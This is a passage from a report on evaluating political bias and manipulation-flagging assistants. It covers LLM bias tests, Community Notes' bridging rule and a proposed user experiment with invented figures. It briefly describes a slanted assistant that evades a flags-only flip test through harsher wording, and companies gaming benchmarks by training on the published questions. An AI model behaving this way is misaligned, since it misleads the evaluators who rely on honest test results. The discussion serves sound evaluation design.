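OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes a different approach, with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one. GPT-5 grades every answer for five faults:

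- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones, and strongly charged liberal questions led to more biased answers than charged conservative ones did. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above 0. Testers could also score both the flags and a careful person's notes with the same grader, to see how low a score they can reasonably expect.

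OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers show signs of political bias. The company acknowledges that few users ask politically slanted questions, which partly explains the low figure. The share of political answers that show signs of bias would be more informative.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, argues that a chatbot can help both sides equally while describing them very differently. The test pairs 50 topics from opposite sides of American politics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, and asks the chatbot to argue for and against each. One judge scores how helpful the answers are, and another compares the rhetoric of the two answers using a list of 38 techniques, including cherry-picking and selective caveats.

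GPT-5.5 scored 90% on Anthropic's even-handedness test but only 38% on symmetry of rhetoric. In one example, it gave a long, sweeping critique of Christianity but declined to make a blanket attack on Islam and instead criticized particular practices and movements.

The 38% reflects a strict standard under which even slight asymmetries lose points. GPT-5.5 was also the judge for the published scores, though other judges ranked the models in the same order. Paired topics aren't always equivalent, so some differences in treatment may be justified. Anthropic had already noted that adding requirements makes it less likely that any model will count as even-handed.

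The criticism applies to flags. In the Safer Nights example, the slanted assistant flagged fear in both hospital e-mails but worded the charity's flag more harshly. It could pass a flip test that only counts flags, so testers also need to compare the wording of the notes, perhaps by hiding which side each note is about and asking readers how serious the fault sounds.

A second criticism is that the result depends on the judge, and independent use of Anthropic's method supports this. Amayuelas and colleagues graded 12,318 pairs and found that 14.5% were uneven. The problems were concentrated in gender, immigration and climate change, where only 60% to 75% of pairs were even-handed. When judges from three developers graded the same pairs, they rated between 85.9% and 97.2% of them even-handed. That 11-point spread is larger than the gap between the best model and GPT-5 in Anthropic's results.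 However, the judges agreed on which topics were worst and which side benefited, so this kind of test is better at locating a slant than at measuring its size.

Other tests have reached different results on similar models. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, a Washington Post test, Schaul (2026) put political questions to the models behind several chatbots. ChatGPT's model gave only left-leaning arguments in nearly every answer, while Gemini presented both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) compared about 148,000 AI-written texts with the positions of Swedish parties. GPT's texts were mostly neutral and balanced, and only Grok stood out, on migration, crime and gender. The questions, tasks, countries and possibly the model versions differed, so both results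 could be right. A company could choose whichever test suited it, which is a good reason for outsiders to choose the tests.

Makers can also train their models to do well on a test. Phan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on about 1,000 prompts to treat opposing topics consistently. Its score on Anthropic's test rose from 82% to 98%, which suggests the training generalised, since the test's prompts are quite different from the training prompts. But a company that trained on the published test questions could get a high score without making its model more consistent on other prompts. Forethought recommends varying the methods from time to time, and testers of flags could write new pairs for each round and keep them secret until it is over.

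Phan and colleagues also point out that the midpoint between two sides may not be the position most people hold. Similarly, a perfectly symmetrical assistant doesn't judge which campaign is right, so it could flag the charity and the council in the same way even if one of them were lying about the number of patients.

### The rule behind Community Notes

Community Notes, a large system on the social network X, already decides which critical comments to show on disputed political content. Volunteers write notes that add context to posts and rate each other's notes as helpful or not. *The Making of Community Notes*, by Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, explains how the rule for showing a note changed. In the early pilot, 84% of a note's ratings had to be positive. If 84 of 100 raters supported the charity, they could get a note attacking the council shown even if every council supporter rated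 it unhelpful.

X now shows a note only when people who have disagreed in their past ratings both find it helpful. If no note meets that standard, none appears. The system doesn't ask anybody about their politics, because it works out who usually disagrees from their rating histories. In simplified form, it predicts a rating like this:

$$\text{rating} = \text{general helpfulness} + (\text{rater's leaning} \times \text{note's leaning})$$

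Suppose the charity's supporters have a leaning of +1 and the council's supporters have −1. A note reading "The council is lying about Larkfield" might have a general helpfulness of 0.1 and a leaning of 0.8, so the charity's supporters would rate it 0.9 and the council's −0.7. "The council votes in six weeks" might have a general helpfulness of 0.6 and a leaning of 0.1, so the two groups would rate it 0.7 and 0.5. Only the second note would appear, because the system selects for general helpfulness and discounts the part of the rating that comes from shared leanings. Baxter and colleagues say that opponents tend to agree on notes about specific facts, such as a note that a video of a bombing is two years old.

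The rule greatly limits how many notes appear and how quickly. *Beyond Community Notes* (Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 56 studies of the system. About 90% of proposed notes never appear, either because too few people rate them or because the raters don't agree, and those that do appear often arrive after long delays. Published notes can reduce both the spread of misleading posts and people's belief in them. Baxter and colleagues reply that it is right to hide many of the proposed notes because they are inaccurate or badly written. That is fair, but the 90% probably includes accurate notes that one side disliked or that nobody rated.

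Testers could show each flag to people from both camps and count how many flags get approval from raters who usually disagree, which is the rule X uses for notes. Dana's assistant can't use this rule directly, because her e-mail has one reader and she won't wait hours for a verdict, but delays don't matter in a test. If flags were approved at the same rate as notes on X, only 135 of the 1,350 flags in the first example would pass.

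Forethought suggests training software to predict which notes a broad range of readers would find helpful, so that notes can appear before anyone has rated them. An assistant's maker could do the same for flags on private messages. Testers would then have to check the predictions against the reactions of real people whose ratings were not used to train the software.

Approval from both sides also isn't the same as accuracy. If the charity's supporters always objected to flags on its fear appeals, the rule would hide all those flags, including the correct ones. And if both sides considered "consolidated" an ordinary word, neither would object if the assistant failed to flag it as a euphemism.

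Outsiders can check these problems on X, which publishes its code, notes and ratings. Lloyd and colleagues found that Meta, TikTok and YouTube say they based their versions on X's algorithm, but none of the three publishes its code or data.

### Testing the effect on users

An accurate, neutral assistant could still make people worse at judging messages. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to read either a manipulative message for a false claim or an honest message for a true one, with or without flags. These invented results give each group's average belief shift on a 100-point scale:

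| Group | Shift from manipulative message | Shift from honest message | Honest minus manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 15 | 12 | −3 |
| Assistant 1 | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| Assistant 2 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| Deliberately wrong flags | 16 | 3 | −13 |

Both assistants cut the effect of the manipulative message by 11 points. Assistant 1 leaves the honest message almost as persuasive as before, while Assistant 2 makes its users reject the honest message too. An experiment with no honest chatbot, such as DISARM's, would give the same result for both assistants.

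In the group with deliberately wrong flags, the assistant puts plausible false alarms on the honest message and leaves the manipulative one unmarked. If people check the flags, their results should resemble those of the group that sees no flags. Here the honest message loses nine of its 12 points, so most people have accepted the flags without checking them. Researchers would have to explain the deception afterwards and correct any false beliefs. Another group could see the assistant's usual mixture of right and wrong flags, since that is what real users would get.

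This design would need about 3,000 people. Individual belief shifts in Smith and colleagues' experiment had a standard deviation of about 24 points, so an experiment would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference between two groups. Checking whether flags reduce the effect of manipulative messages by six points more than the effect of honest ones would take about 500 people in each of the six groups formed by two kinds of message and three flag conditions. Researchers could recruit fewer people by having each person read several messages of both kinds, but people who had seen obviously wrong flags on one message might distrust the flags on the next.

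A small belief shift isn't always a good result. The Larkfield appeal mixes a reasonable cause with a false deadline, so it isn't obvious how far it should move Dana. Researchers could add a group who read a full account of the council's plan, checked by both sides, before seeing the e-mail. The flags would then succeed if they moved people's beliefs closer to that group's. Suppose the average rating for the chance of having no emergency care nearby is 70 out of 100 among readers without flags, 20 among well-informed readers, and 35 among readers with flags. The flags would have closed 70% of the gap. By the same standard, a donation would count against the flags only if well-informed people were much less likely to give.

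Besides belief, Smith and colleagues recommend measuring whether people recognise manipulation, adjust their trust, resist, get the chatbot to stop, or leave the conversation. They warn that a protective interface could become a "protective honeypot" that reassures people enough to keep them talking to a manipulative system. Similarly, an e-mail user might open more messages from a dubious sender because she expects the assistant to protect her. Researchers could test for this by giving people the chance to stop reading or unsubscribe.

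Existing studies cover parts of this programme:

| Test | Who has run something like it |
|---|---|
| Flags scored against people's marks | Many teams, including Creanga and colleagues and Jose and colleagues, mostly on news |
| Flags scored on ordinary inboxes, where manipulation is rare | Nobody seems to have published one |
| Paired prompts on a chatbot's own answers | Anthropic, Phan and colleagues, Amayuelas and colleagues |
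| Flip tests on flags for other people's messages | Nobody seems to have published one |
| Manipulative chats with and without flags | Smith and colleagues, Poonsiriwong and colleagues |
| Warnings on both true and false content | Jamieson and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues, Hartwig and colleagues |
| Deliberately wrong warnings | Gupta and colleagues, Hartwig and colleagues |

Hartwig and colleagues came closest to the full design for users, because they combined true and false posts with correct and faulty warnings. But those warnings mostly concerned whether a post was true. To test an assistant like Dana's, researchers could keep the design, replace "probably false" with the name of a technique, and use messages in which some frightening claims are true and some calm ones are false.
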